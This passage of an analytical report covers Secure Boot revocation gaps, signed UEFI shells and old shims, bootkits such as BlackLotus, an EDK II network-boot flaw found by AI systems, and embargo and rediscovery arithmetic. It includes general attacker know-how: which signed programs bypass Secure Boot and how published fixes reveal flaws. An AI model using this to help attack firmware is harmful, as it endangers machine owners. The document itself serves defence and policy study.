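These shims are signed under the certificate Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011, which expired on June 27, 2026, 18 days after the revocation. Firmware ignores the expiry date, so a machine without the June dbx update still accepts all 11 shims.

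Once the old Secure Boot certificates expire, machines without the new ones cannot receive later revocations. In Maruccia's *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*, Nuno Costa of Microsoft warns that these machines become "increasingly exposed" as researchers discover new boot flaws.

A machine that misses the certificate change keeps accepting old programs and loses the ability to block more of them. The June 9 revocation came about two weeks before the old certificate for authorising dbx changes expired. Machines with only that certificate could presumably still accept that revocation, but they may not be able to accept the next one.

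Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Secure Boot 2023 updates are failing across some PCs* (2026) describes a "grueling" time installing the new certificates on 10 to 15 PCs, and blames inconsistent firmware and confusing advice from manufacturers. One person's PCs can't show how common the failures are, but they do show that an update sent by Microsoft can fail because of the manufacturer's firmware.

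### How many programs firmware accepts

The 11 shims are a small part of what firmware will run. *Signed and Dangerous* (Pagani and Vasilenko, 2025) examines more than 10 million UEFI modules that Binarly collected, about 8,900 of them signed. It uses the db and dbx from roughly 4,000 firmware images that major manufacturers had released over the previous four years to determine which modules each image would accept.

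Between them, the images accepted 7,157 modules. The average image accepted about 1,500, and some accepted more than 4,000. About 1,150 of the modules (16%) were signed with Microsoft's keys, and nearly all the rest with device makers' keys. Because most PCs accept Microsoft's third-party certificate, those 1,150 probably make up much of the average image's total. A module signed by a device maker generally starts only on machines that contain that maker's certificate.

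These figures describe opportunities for an attacker, not known flaws, and most of the modules may be harmless. The researchers could count only modules they had collected, so the true totals are higher. The figures may also be too high for some machines in use, because the researchers used the dbx inside each firmware image, and a machine may have received later revocations from its operating system.

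Among the accepted modules, Binarly found the flawed update tool that Microsoft revoked in June 2025. Binarly also found 30 copies of the UEFI shell, a command line for technicians. The shell can change memory, including the data that the firmware uses to enforce Secure Boot. Its makers designed it to do this, so the ability is not a programming error, and they signed the shell for use on ordinary machines. The 30 copies affected seven manufacturers and hundreds of device models.

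Sixteen of the 30 came from a search of VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. The search covered only one year of uploads, so Pagani and Vasilenko expect many more to exist. In *Signed and Dangerous*, a talk on the same research, Matrosov and Pagani suggest that organisations for which Secure Boot is critical should install their own certificates. These organisations would then control which programs start, but they would have to sign every legitimate boot program and every update themselves.

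### Three notices and many missing answers

In 2026, CERT/CC published three notices that show how the repair depends on where the flaw is. Each notice lists the companies CERT/CC contacted and whether their products were affected.

| Date of notice | Problem | Repair | Companies with status "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 11 shims signed by Microsoft | A common dbx update from Microsoft | 34 of 38 |
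| June 18 | 12 listed programs signed by device makers | Revocations specific to each maker | 20 of 27 |
| September 8 | A UEFI shell stored inside the firmware | New firmware from each maker | 16 of 22 |

The figures show that an owner often can't learn from the central notice whether a particular machine needs a repair. But the last column is a poor measure of who has fixed what. Microsoft issued the revocation on June 9, yet that day's notice lists its status as "unknown".

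CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (June 18, 2026) covers 11 UEFI shells and one copy of GRUB2. A machine is at risk only if it accepts the relevant maker's certificate, so each program exposes fewer machines than an old shim does. But the revocations are more scattered, because they have to go to owners of particular brands of machine.

Two of the replies show how easily an old program can stay in use. GIGABYTE said it would remove its signed tool from its firmware update package. This stops new downloads, but existing copies keep their valid signature until someone revokes it. AMD said the affected product no longer received security support and declined to issue a CVE number for that reason. Its policy allows this, but ending support doesn't revoke a signature either.

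The September notice, CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026), describes a shell stored in the firmware chip. Many manufacturers include one for repairs and hide it when Secure Boot is on. Stas Lyakhov of the firmware security company Eclypsium found that an attacker who can change boot settings could start it anyway. Insyde explained that code in this part of the chip may run without a signature. Revoking a signed file therefore doesn't solve the problem, and manufacturers have to change the firmware.

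CERT/CC notified most of the companies on April 8 and published its notice five months later. By then, AMI had produced a patch and GIGABYTE had planned to release new firmware by July 14. Cisco, whose servers had a variant of the flaw, sent its statement the day before publication. CERT/CC notes that organisations often have to manage firmware updates separately from operating system updates, sometimes with a special tool for each brand.

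### Whether the revocation list reaches machines

A machine has no internet connection when its firmware first checks a boot program, so the revocation list must already be stored on the machine. Usually the running operating system downloads new entries and passes them to the firmware, which stores them for the next start. New firmware can also contain an updated list.

Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble*, published in January 2025, examined more than 5,000 recent firmware images from nearly all the major manufacturers. Almost 60% contained an outdated dbx. Many images lacked hundreds of hashes, which one late update can't explain. Part of the 60% could still reflect small gaps, since an image shipped shortly before an update would lack the newest entries.

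Windows could usually add the entries missing from an outdated image later, because 99% of the images Binarly examined contained Microsoft's KEK certificate. The danger is greater for machines that rarely receive updates and for those that start before the operating system has delivered any.

Even a machine that installed every update could miss a revocation, because different sources distributed different versions of the revocation list. Windows users received the list from Microsoft, Linux users received it through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS), and many device makers followed the copy on the UEFI Forum's website. In January 2025, Microsoft's list had 643 entries, the UEFI Forum's files had 596, and LVFS still offered a version from May 2023. Linux users therefore lacked revocations that Microsoft had announced in July 2024, including one for a program that could bypass Secure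 Boot.

Binarly found that Microsoft's July 2024 packages listed the newly revoked programs in a human-readable table but left them out of the file that firmware uses. Windows users may have been no better protected than Linux users during those months. The three sources matched again by January 21, 2025.

In 2022, the UEFI Forum added two flawed drivers to the revocation list using the wrong kind of hash. The entries looked correct, but they could never match the hash that firmware calculates for a program. They had no effect for more than a year, until ESET discovered the error.

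ESET and CERT/CC both provide ways to check whether a particular machine has the June 2026 revocations, but neither reports how many machines have them. Binarly's results show that old revocation lists were common in firmware as sold, but the number of computers in use that still accept the 11 shims is unknown.

### Why the list cannot simply grow

The limited size of dbx also restricts revocation. Each revoked file takes up 48 bytes: 32 for its hash and 16 for an identifier that shows who supplied the entry. The shim project puts the space typically available at 32 kB. Counting 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte, that allows:

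32 × 1,024 / 48 ≈ 682 entries

The real limit is slightly lower because the list also needs space for headings and may contain certificates, which are longer than hashes. The shim project's figures for BootHole are consistent with the same arithmetic. The 150 hashes would take 150 × 48 = 7,200 bytes. That leaves about 3,000 of the reported 10 kB for three certificates, or roughly 1,000 bytes each, which is a normal size for a certificate.

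| Revocation | File hashes | Space for the hashes |
|---|---|---|
| BootHole, 2020 | 150 | 7,200 bytes, plus three certificates |
| Flawed update tool, June 2025 | 14 | 672 bytes |
| ESET's 11 shims, June 2026 | 11 | 528 bytes |

Revoking a few forgotten programs therefore takes little space in dbx. Revoking a flawed program takes much more when many suppliers have built their own copies. After BootHole, dbx could be almost 15 kB in size, which left about 17 kB free, enough for one more event as large as BootHole but not two.

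Microsoft's 643 entries in January 2025 would have taken nearly 31 kB to store together, though no machine stores them all because there are separate files for different processor types. That total is close enough to the storage limit to show why Microsoft and the shim developers wanted something shorter than a list of files.

SBAT makes frequent discoveries much easier to deal with. If language models find flaws in GRUB2 several times a year, the developers can keep raising its minimum number without using more space. Suppliers still have to build, sign and test a new version each time. Microsoft introduced a similar version number for the Windows bootloader in April 2024.

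Version numbers also cause problems for owners. Ubuntu's *SBAT Revocations* warns that some older installation media, including those for version 20.04.5, contain a shim that Microsoft has since revoked through dbx. To boot from them, the owner must reset the Secure Boot keys in the firmware settings. Someone who keeps an old disc for emergencies may discover this only after the main system has failed.

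Unsupported products are another difficulty. If such a product uses GRUB2, the common minimum will eventually rise above its version and block it. But a supplier may have combined GRUB2 with its own closed-source kernel, whose number never changes. The shim project recommends that suppliers raise the minimum for a retired product above its last release. This would block the product on Secure Boot machines, so a supplier whose customers still use it may be reluctant.

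### Embedded devices

Most of these mechanisms do not exist on embedded devices. A router or machine controller that starts with U-Boot usually has neither Microsoft's certificates nor a shared dbx, and no company sends revocations to all such devices. ESET's old shims would be useless against such a device, but its owner depends entirely on the device maker for fixes.

A manufacturer typically takes a version of U-Boot or Barebox, adds code for its own board and keeps the result as a separate copy, called a fork. Corrections in the main project don't reach the fork automatically. An engineer has to notice the correction, judge whether it applies, merge it and test the result on the hardware. The manufacturer then has to sign the new bootloader and deliver it. The correction for the Barebox flaws that Microsoft reported in 2025 added only 13 lines, but every fork needed all of this work before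 its users benefited.

Copied code makes it harder to tell which products are affected. A manufacturer might know that it uses U-Boot but not that U-Boot has a flaw closely matching one reported in GRUB2. If a supplier delivered the board software years ago, the manufacturer may not have anyone who can rebuild it.

There is no survey of U-Boot and Barebox forks comparable to Binarly's study of UEFI firmware. The history of shim gives some idea of what to expect. Suppliers made their own versions, and some did not adopt the main project's fixes. Manufacturers of cheap devices are probably no more careful, since many of them have less contact with the projects whose code they use.

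Some devices have no update channel. The manufacturer may have provided no way to replace the bootloader, or only a procedure that requires a technician with a cable. Other devices can update the kernel and applications over the internet but not the bootloader, because a power failure during a bootloader update could leave the device unable to start. Owners of such devices benefit little from a notice that a fix is available.

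On devices that do receive updates, the manufacturer has to stop attackers from reinstalling the old bootloader. It can use its own list of revoked programs, or a counter in the chip that only increases, so that the device rejects any bootloader with a lower number. Without such a measure, a correctly signed old version remains usable, as it does on a PC.

### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

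The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) gives manufacturers legal duties in this area. It covers hardware and software meant to connect to a device or network, which includes PCs and servers as well as most embedded devices. Its duties apply in stages, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess whether products comply |
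| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | The main duties on secure design and the handling of flaws |

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the reporting duty starts in September. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs for these reports. National response teams pass each report on to other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

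A flaw found by a language model would often fall outside these rules. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's report doesn't meet that test, however serious the flaw.

The Act leaves a larger gap for older products. Its reporting duty covers them, but its main duties will apply to a product placed on the market before December 11, 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it. Suppose a router sold in 2024 contains an old fork of U-Boot, and a researcher reports an overflow in it in 2028. The manufacturer has to report the flaw to the authorities only if attackers use it, and the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines then apply. Even then, the Act's main duties don't require the manufacturer to repair the router, and the deadline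 for the final report starts only when a corrective or protective measure exists.

For newer products, Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* says manufacturers will have to manage flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. This should make it much harder to sell a device that nobody can update. But a controller may stay in a factory for fifteen years, and the Act exempts some kinds of embedded device, such as medical devices and motor vehicles.

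The Act places most of the responsibility on the company that sells the product. Open-source software that nobody makes money from is outside its scope, and organisations that support open-source projects will have only limited reporting duties, from December 2027. A manufacturer therefore can't expect a bootloader project to meet these duties for it. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that national market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules. The reporting duty is recent and the main duties have not yet begun, so it is too early to know whether more devices will receive fixes.

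### Whether new flaws matter while old programs still work

Firmware accepts many old programs, which is an argument against worrying much about boot flaws found by AI. An attacker who wants to bypass Secure Boot can already use a forgotten shim or a signed UEFI shell, and ESET stresses that this requires no new vulnerability and little skill. By this argument, finding another overflow in GRUB2, with or without a language model, would add very little to what the attacker can already do.

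This argument is reasonable for many PCs. The GRUB2 flaws Microsoft reported in 2025 mostly required high privileges on the machine, and an attacker who had them could have copied over one of the shims ESET reported instead. The shim would probably have been easier to use, because some of the programs it accepts load unsigned code without any memory error. As long as such programs remain usable, revoking them may protect more people than finding another flaw like the ones in GRUB2.

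But the argument weakens as the revocations arrive. A machine with the June 2026 update rejects the 11 shims, and a Secured-core PC with default settings would not have accepted them even without it. On these machines, a new flaw in a current bootloader could be very useful to an attacker. The argument also doesn't apply to an embedded device that checks its boot code against its manufacturer's own key. An old shim won't start there, so a flaw in the device's copy of U-Boot may be the only practical way past the check.

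To use an old shim, an attacker must already control the machine or have physical access to it. An attacker needs neither to exploit CVE-2026-97631, the EDK II flaw that researchers at Anthropic and Google reported, because it can be reached over a network.

Revocation can't fix this flaw, because dbx and SBAT only control which programs may start. The flawed driver is part of the firmware, and the attacker doesn't need to bring a program to the machine, so there is no old file whose hash Microsoft could add to dbx. Clubic notes that the fix doesn't change Secure Boot keys or certificates. It has to reach each machine as new firmware, through the slow chain of suppliers and manufacturers.

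The added danger depends on the network. Infobae reports that the message can come from any distance, while Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* says that the attacker needs access to the network near the target. They can both be right if Infobae is describing what the driver accepts and Root.cz is describing what a typical company network lets through.

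Until the new firmware arrives, owners can also protect themselves by turning off network booting if they don't need it, as Root.cz advises. A data centre that relies on network booting can't easily do this, and the flaw gives an outsider a way into it that none of the old signed programs provided.

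## Evidence about attackers: rediscovery and exploitation

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all used language models to find flaws in boot code. Attackers could do the same, but this isn't evidence that they have. Researchers have caught and studied a few real boot attacks. Laboratory tests measure what a model can do under chosen conditions. Cases where two parties find the same flaw give some idea of how long flaws stay secret. Most other claims about attackers are inferences from their motives and habits.

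### BlackLotus and HybridPetya

BlackLotus was the first publicly known UEFI bootkit that could bypass Secure Boot. Its seller advertised it on hacking forums for $5,000 from at least October 6, 2022. According to ESET (2023), it could run on a fully updated Windows 11 machine, turn off disk encryption and Windows Defender, and then download more malware.

BlackLotus used a flaw, CVE-2022-21894, that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Working exploit code had been public since that August. Nobody had revoked the old signed boot programs, so BlackLotus brought its own copies to the victim's machine. ESET thinks the developer probably adapted the published code without needing to understand it deeply.

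HybridPetya is ransomware that resembles NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion of damage in 2017. It encrypts the index that Windows uses to find files on a disk. One version bypasses Secure Boot through CVE-2024-7344, a flaw in a boot program signed by Microsoft. ESET disclosed the flaw in January 2025 but left out the finer details of how to exploit it, which the malware's author probably worked out by examining the flawed program.

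| | BlackLotus | HybridPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | CVE-2022-21894 | CVE-2024-7344 |
| Already public | A fix and working exploit code | A general description |
| Revocation of the old programs | Still missing in March 2023 | January 2025 |
| First known trace | Advertisement in October 2022 | Upload to VirusTotal in February 2025 |
| Use in attacks | A few detections by ESET | None known |

Leaving out the details did not stop HybridPetya's author, but revocation limited the damage the malware could do, because its bypass fails on any machine that has the January 2025 dbx update. When ESET described BlackLotus, even fully updated machines had no such protection against it.

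ESET counts HybridPetya as at least the fourth publicly known bootkit, real or experimental, that can bypass Secure Boot. The others are BlackLotus, Bootkitty, and an experimental backdoor for Microsoft's Hyper-V. Bootkitty, which targets Linux and exploits LogoFAIL, appeared on VirusTotal in November 2024, nearly a year after Binarly made LogoFAIL public. The Hacker News reported no evidence that Bootkitty had been used in attacks.

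Attackers were interested in firmware before any of these. The Hacker News also describes MosaicRegressor, malware hidden in modified firmware, which Kaspersky traced to several dozen victims between 2017 and 2019. The campaign targeted diplomats and members of a non-governmental organisation. In 2020, the criminal malware TrickBot began checking machines for well-known firmware flaws.

Few bootkits are on record, and the best-documented ones used flaws that were already public. The record is probably incomplete, because researchers can study only the malware they catch, and an attacker with an unknown boot flaw has good reason to use it rarely.

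### Whether AI played a part

None of these reports links a boot attack to a flaw that an AI system found. BlackLotus went on sale before ChatGPT was released. ESET's analysis of HybridPetya contains no evidence that the malware's author used a language model to examine the flawed program, though that remains possible.

In May 2026, The Insider's *Google впервые зафиксировала использование AI для создания эксплойта уязвимости «нулевого дня»* reported that Google had found what it believes is the first case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The flaw was in ordinary software, a widely used web administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor login, although an attacker still needed a valid user's credentials. Google said the criminals had planned a mass attack, which it helped prevent. The flaw was an error in the program's logic, a kind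 Google considers current models particularly good at finding.

Google based its judgement largely on the style of the script, which contained many explanatory comments, an invented severity score and textbook-style Python code. Researchers usually get a bootkit as compiled code, without comments or much of the original style. They might therefore study a boot attack that relied on AI without being able to tell that it did.

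### Six weeks after the EDK II advisory

On December 2, 2026, 41 days after TianoCore published its advisory on CVE-2026-97631, ThreatRoundup reported no known attacks using the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws. EPSS, a statistical forecast, put the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at 1.7%, which is low but higher than the forecast for about 78% of all flaws with CVE numbers.

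ThreatRoundup also mentions reports of exploit code in three public GitHub repositories. It warns that fake exploits that infect the researchers who download them are common, so these reports don't show that any of the code works.

Before that, TechRadar had quoted Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who wrote that it would be "trivial for advanced hackers" to build an exploit from the public fix. The lack of reported attacks does not prove him wrong, because a capable attacker may have an exploit but no suitable target yet. Attacks would also be hard to notice, since a crash could look like an ordinary failed network start and a restart erases the attacker's code from memory. At most, the lack of reports suggests that no large, easily noticed campaign took place in those six weeks.

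### What models have done in laboratory tests

Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models are among the clearest evidence that a language model can write advanced exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page gives three examples. Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser to escape the isolation of both the browser and the operating system. On Linux and other systems, it turned limited access into greater privileges. It also wrote an exploit for a FreeBSD file server that gave full control to an attacker with no account.

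Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This suggests expertise may matter less than it did for HybridPetya, whose author probably had to reverse-engineer a program. However, the engineers worked at the company that built the model, so they probably had much better access to it and to computing power than most attackers would.

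None of the named targets is boot code. In some ways boot code should be easier to attack, because it lacks most of the memory protections that a browser exploit has to overcome.

Attacks on firmware are harder to test than attacks on browsers. A model can run a browser thousands of times and learn from its failures, but to do the same with firmware it needs an emulator or the actual device. Most attempts in the test by He and colleagues failed at getting the firmware to run.

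Google's demonstration on EDK II involved boot code, but The Hacker News credits it to Google's team, so it doesn't measure how well a model can write boot exploits on its own.

### From a published fix to an exploit

An attacker doesn't have to find a flaw if a maintainer has just published the fix. The attacker can compare the old and new code to see where the mistake was, then try to build an exploit before owners install the update. Security Boulevard (2026) reported in June that Mythos could produce exploits for already published flaws in minutes or hours. Those times describe only its successes, and its failure rate and the amount of human help it needs matter just as much to an attacker.

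In an article about php2shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, Hackaday likewise wrote that AI tools are cutting the time from published details to a working exploit to hours. According to the security company Akamai, attempts to exploit php2shell began before most administrators knew they had anything to fix. But Hackaday added that researchers were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack, so attempts may start within hours even if a reliable exploit takes much longer.

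Criminals can also move quickly when someone else publishes the exploit. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported an ESET researcher's assessment that a ransomware group called The Gentlemen was unusually quick to adopt newly published exploit code for attacks that put an old, vulnerable driver on the victim's machine. The article does not attribute the group's speed to AI. BlackLotus used much the same approach with boot programs.

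Faster exploits are a particular problem for firmware because fixes arrive slowly. ThreatRoundup cites an Anthropic estimate that critical UEFI fixes take six to 12 months or more to reach machines in use. Suppose a server receives its new firmware 12 months after the fix becomes public. If an exploit takes seven months to appear, as it did with the flaw BlackLotus used, attackers have five months to use it on that server. If it takes a week, they have more than 11 months.

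Cutting the time needed to write an exploit from a week to an hour would give attackers only one more week to use it. For boot code, most of the harm from faster exploit writing therefore comes long before models can write exploits in minutes. Getting updated firmware to owners faster would help more than slowing attackers by a few days.

### Why rediscovery matters

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds the same flaw. The rate of rediscovery affects the value of both finding a flaw and keeping it secret.

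If a researcher finds a flaw in EDK II and tells only the vendors, the value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find it. If nobody else would find it for 20 years, secrecy protects every affected machine while the vendors work, and publishing early would create most of the danger. If a criminal group would find it next month, the researcher helps owners by getting repairs started first, but secrecy stops protecting them next month. It may then harm them, because they don't know to turn off network booting.

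ThreatRoundup reports that EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping a flaw secret gains little when someone else's AI can find it cheaply. Whether they are right depends largely on how often others independently rediscover flaws. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a stock of unknown flaws within a year. That estimate predates capable language models and isn't specific to boot code, so it is best treated as a historical baseline.

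### The chance of rediscovery during an embargo

A simple formula converts a rate into the chance that someone else finds a flaw while it is under embargo:

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Here λ is the average number of rediscoveries per year, and T is the length of the embargo in years. The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that searches don't affect one another.

RAND's figure means that P is 0.057 when T is one year, so λ is about 0.059. Google found the EDK II flaw in May 2026, and the finders had agreed to keep it private until January 2027. Over those eight months, T is 2/3:

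P = 1 − exp(−0.059 × 2/3) ≈ 4%

About four months passed between Google's discovery and Anthropic's. If that were the average gap, λ would be 3:

P = 1 − exp(−3 × 2/3) = 1 − exp(−2) ≈ 86%

The table adds two intermediate assumptions and a 12-month period, roughly the time a firmware fix may need to reach a machine.

| Assumed average time to rediscovery | Chance within 8 months | Chance within 12 months |
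|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND's rate) | 4% | 6% |
| 3 years | 20% | 28% |
| 1 year | 49% | 63% |
| 4 months | 86% | 95% |

At the rediscovery rate RAND found, a long embargo is fairly safe. If flaws were rediscovered after one year on average, the chance of someone else finding the flaw during the embargo would be close to even. A long embargo could therefore become a poor choice well before models cut that average to a few months.

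### Why one pair cannot establish a rate

The four-month figure comes from a single publicised pair of discoveries, which is not enough to establish a rate. Even under the formula's own assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about one month to 13 years. Across that range, the chance of rediscovery during an eight-month embargo varies from about 5% to more than 99%.

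The way this pair came to light makes the estimate less reliable. There was a gap to measure only because both companies found the flaw. AMI published its proposed fix in September, and any later discovery could have drawn on it. A discovery therefore had to come within about four months of Google's to count as independent, so the measured gap would have been short even if independent discoveries were very rare.

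The flaw's history gives another check. Nobody reported the flaw publicly for 18 years. At RAND's rate, a flaw has about a 35% chance of lasting that long:

(1 − 0.057)^18 ≈ 0.35

So the flaw's long survival is ordinary by the old standard. If the average gap between discoveries were four months, surviving for 18 years would be practically impossible. Either the rate of discovery rose sharply once models became good enough, or the second discovery came unusually soon after the first by chance.

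Luck is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. At RAND's rate, a given flaw has about a 2% chance of being rediscovered within four months, so if AI systems found 100 flaws, someone else would find about two of them in that time. Those two would be the most likely to attract attention.

Still, this flaw gives some reason to think that the rate has risen, though it is only one case. According to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*, several fuzzing projects started after Quarkslab published the PixieFail flaws in the same network code. Those projects used older tools and evidently missed this flaw, which two AI systems then found in one year.

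Microsoft's 2025 audit of GRUB2 is a fairer sample, because it includes flaws that only one party reported. Outside researchers had probably also found two of Microsoft's 11 flaws, or 18%. Most of the discovery dates are unknown, so this share can't be turned into a yearly rate. It also reflects a period when several people were examining GRUB2 at once.

All these finders reported what they found, but attackers usually keep quiet about the flaws they find, so public records miss some rediscoveries. Those records also can't show whether an attacker would have searched the same code with an equally good model.

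### What repeated searches suggest

The rate of rediscovery depends on how often people search the code and how likely each search is to find the flaw. MacDonald and colleagues' tests of Mjolnir on root-of-trust firmware give a rough idea of the chance per search. Five runs with one model found 25 distinct issues, of which three appeared in every run, six in two to four runs, and 16 in only one.

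From those counts, an issue reported in one run had a chance of roughly 40% to 60% of appearing in any other given run. At 40%, the chance that at least one of three further runs would report it is:

1 − (1 − 0.4)^3 ≈ 78%

An attacker who used a similar system on the same code might find the same flaws within a few searches. But every run in the comparison used the same model, instructions and code, which made rediscovery more likely. Some of the issues may have been false positives. A different system might find different flaws, and an attacker might never choose that firmware.

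The average also hides large differences in how likely flaws are to be rediscovered. A model may find an easy flaw in nearly every run and a hard one almost never. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and take an average of four months to be rediscovered, while the other half are hard and follow RAND's rate. The average chance of rediscovery over an eight-month embargo is about 45%, but the chance is 86% for the easy flaws and 4% for the hard ones. The finder could get some idea of how easy a flaw is to find by repeating the search and counting how often the model reports it.

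### What still holds attackers back

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Exploiting the GRUB2 file system flaws or the old shims also requires administrator rights or physical access, and BlackLotus's installer needed administrator rights. A model can't give an attacker physical access, but it may help them gain administrator rights, since Mythos Preview wrote exploits that raised an attacker's privileges on Linux.

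The main obstacle to exploiting CVE-2026-97631 is reaching the machine while it boots over the network. TecnoAndroid says there is no evidence that the flaw could give an outsider initial access to an organisation. The attacker could be someone who has already broken into another machine there or, as Infobae notes, a malicious insider.

Attackers also need to know which firmware build a device runs. Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, whom TecnoAndroid cites, says they must adapt an exploit to each model, version and configuration.

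Of these obstacles, language models seem most likely to lower the last. Many manufacturers let anyone download their firmware, so an attacker can often study a build without buying the machine. Adapting an exploit is repetitive, and an attacker with a test machine can easily check the result. In a hypothetical example, a specialist who needs two weeks per build would take 40 weeks to adapt an exploit to 20 builds, while a model that could adapt one each night would take 20 days. Anthropic's published examples don't include this task. Even with such a model, the attacker would have to find out which build the target runs, and a wrong guess could crash the machine and alert its owner.

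According to Hackaday, HD Moore, the creator of Metasploit, expects the EDK II flaw to be a "forever" bug because it will remain in systems that no longer receive support. An exploit for such systems would stay useful for years, so even slow, manual adaptation could be worth an attacker's effort.

Attackers also choose between boot flaws and easier methods. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, argues that they are turning to the "dusty corners" of company networks, including firmware and the controllers that manage servers remotely, because defenders can see little there. This is a plausible inference, but the company benefits from the concern. Schneier wrote that even novice hackers could use the old signed shims, so most criminals have little reason to pay for a search for new boot flaws until their targets have installed the revocations.

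## Disclosure and access: how finders, vendors and AI developers handle dual use

Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google planned to disclose CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II's network boot code, in January 2027, which would have given vendors time to prepare new firmware in private. But in September 2026 the firmware supplier AMI publicly posted a proposed fix on GitHub. According to Hackaday, TianoCore had little choice but to publish an advisory once the researchers noticed.

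| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google's review pipeline finds the flaw |
| Early September | Anthropic's model finds it |
| September | AMI posts a proposed fix in public |
| October 15 | TianoCore merges a fix |
| October 22 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| Early December | HPE and Supermicro have updates for several models |
| January 2027 | Disclosure date the finders had planned |

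The weeks between AMI's post and TianoCore's advisory were probably the worst for owners. This period lasted at least 22 days, and up to 51 if AMI posted at the start of September. Anyone who followed EDK II's proposed changes could have studied the flaw, but no one had warned data centres to turn off network booting where they didn't need it.

AMI may have posted the fix by mistake, or an engineer may have submitted it as a routine open-source contribution. GRUB2's maintainers avoided this problem in February 2025 by keeping all 73 patches private until the announcement.

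### How a fix reveals a flaw

GitHub shows the lines a proposed change removes next to the lines it adds. Any correct fix for this flaw has to limit how much of an error message the driver copies, so a reader who sees the new limit learns where it was missing and what kind of input reaches that code. Clubic notes that AMI's proposal made it possible to identify the faulty lines. An attacker who reads the proposal doesn't have to search the whole network package for the flaw, as the AI systems may have done, but still has to turn it into an attack on a particular firmware build.

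Meanwhile, every device keeps running the old code, and TechRadar describes the EDK II fix as only half the work. Any open-source project creates a similar gap when it publishes a fix before its users have installed it. The gap may last days for a web browser that updates itself, but it can last many months for firmware.

A project that describes a security fix as a routine clean-up to hide it from attackers also makes vendors more likely to overlook it. Vendors can miss even an openly described fix, as happened with the ten-year-old flaw in the forgotten shims. They need a clear notice to know which change is urgent.

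### Vendors' updates by early December

HPE and Supermicro had released updates for several models by early December, according to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*, and progress varied among other vendors. Some updates therefore arrived before the planned public disclosure date. The leak may have sped up these releases, but the companies could also have planned them for the embargo period.

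Owners can't tell from the processor brand whether a server is affected. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* reports that Intel found no affected models among its own commercial products that still receive security updates. Intel leaves the vulnerable component out of its reference code, but makers of boards or computers with Intel processors may add it. Arm said the flaw does not affect its products. Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II, contains the component, according to Infobae.

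Owners therefore have to check the firmware on each model. IlSoftware.it warns them not to rely on an operating system update, and advises those without a fix to limit network booting and isolate the networks they use to set up machines. Nobody has published a count of affected servers, so the share that now has the fix is unknown.

### Why embargoes are hard to keep

In coordinated disclosure, the usual process for a serious flaw, the developers get time to write a fix, and companies that use their code hear about it before the public does. Many security teams label such early notices with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which Hackaday explains:

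- TLP:RED limits the information to named recipients.
- TLP:AMBER allows an organisation to share it internally and with clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a trusted community.
- TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone.

These labels have no legal force, so an embargo works only if every recipient respects it. Embargoes on EDK II flaws involve many recipients. A representative of the UEFI Forum told reporters that EDK II is the predominant reference code for the UEFI standard, and practically every independent firmware supplier uses it.

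A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. CERT/CC's notice about the old shims listed 38 companies. Suppose 38 companies know about a flaw, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^38 ≈ 54%

If each company has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 32%. These percentages are only assumptions, but they show that an embargo can easily fail even if every company is fairly careful. Telling fewer companies lowers the risk of a leak, but the companies that aren't told can't prepare a fix.

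Long embargoes have sometimes lasted almost as long as planned. In 2018, the six-month embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre ended only six days early. AMI's proposed fix for EDK II, however, appeared at least three months before the planned date.

### Akamai: protect first, publish second

In October 2026, Akamai published an essay called *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* after the PHP flaw php2shell leaked onto the discussion site Hacker News a day early. According to Hackaday, Akamai objected less to the leak than to the vendors and researchers who then raced to confirm the flaw, reproduce it and publish first. One researcher published a reconstruction of the flaw before a patch existed.

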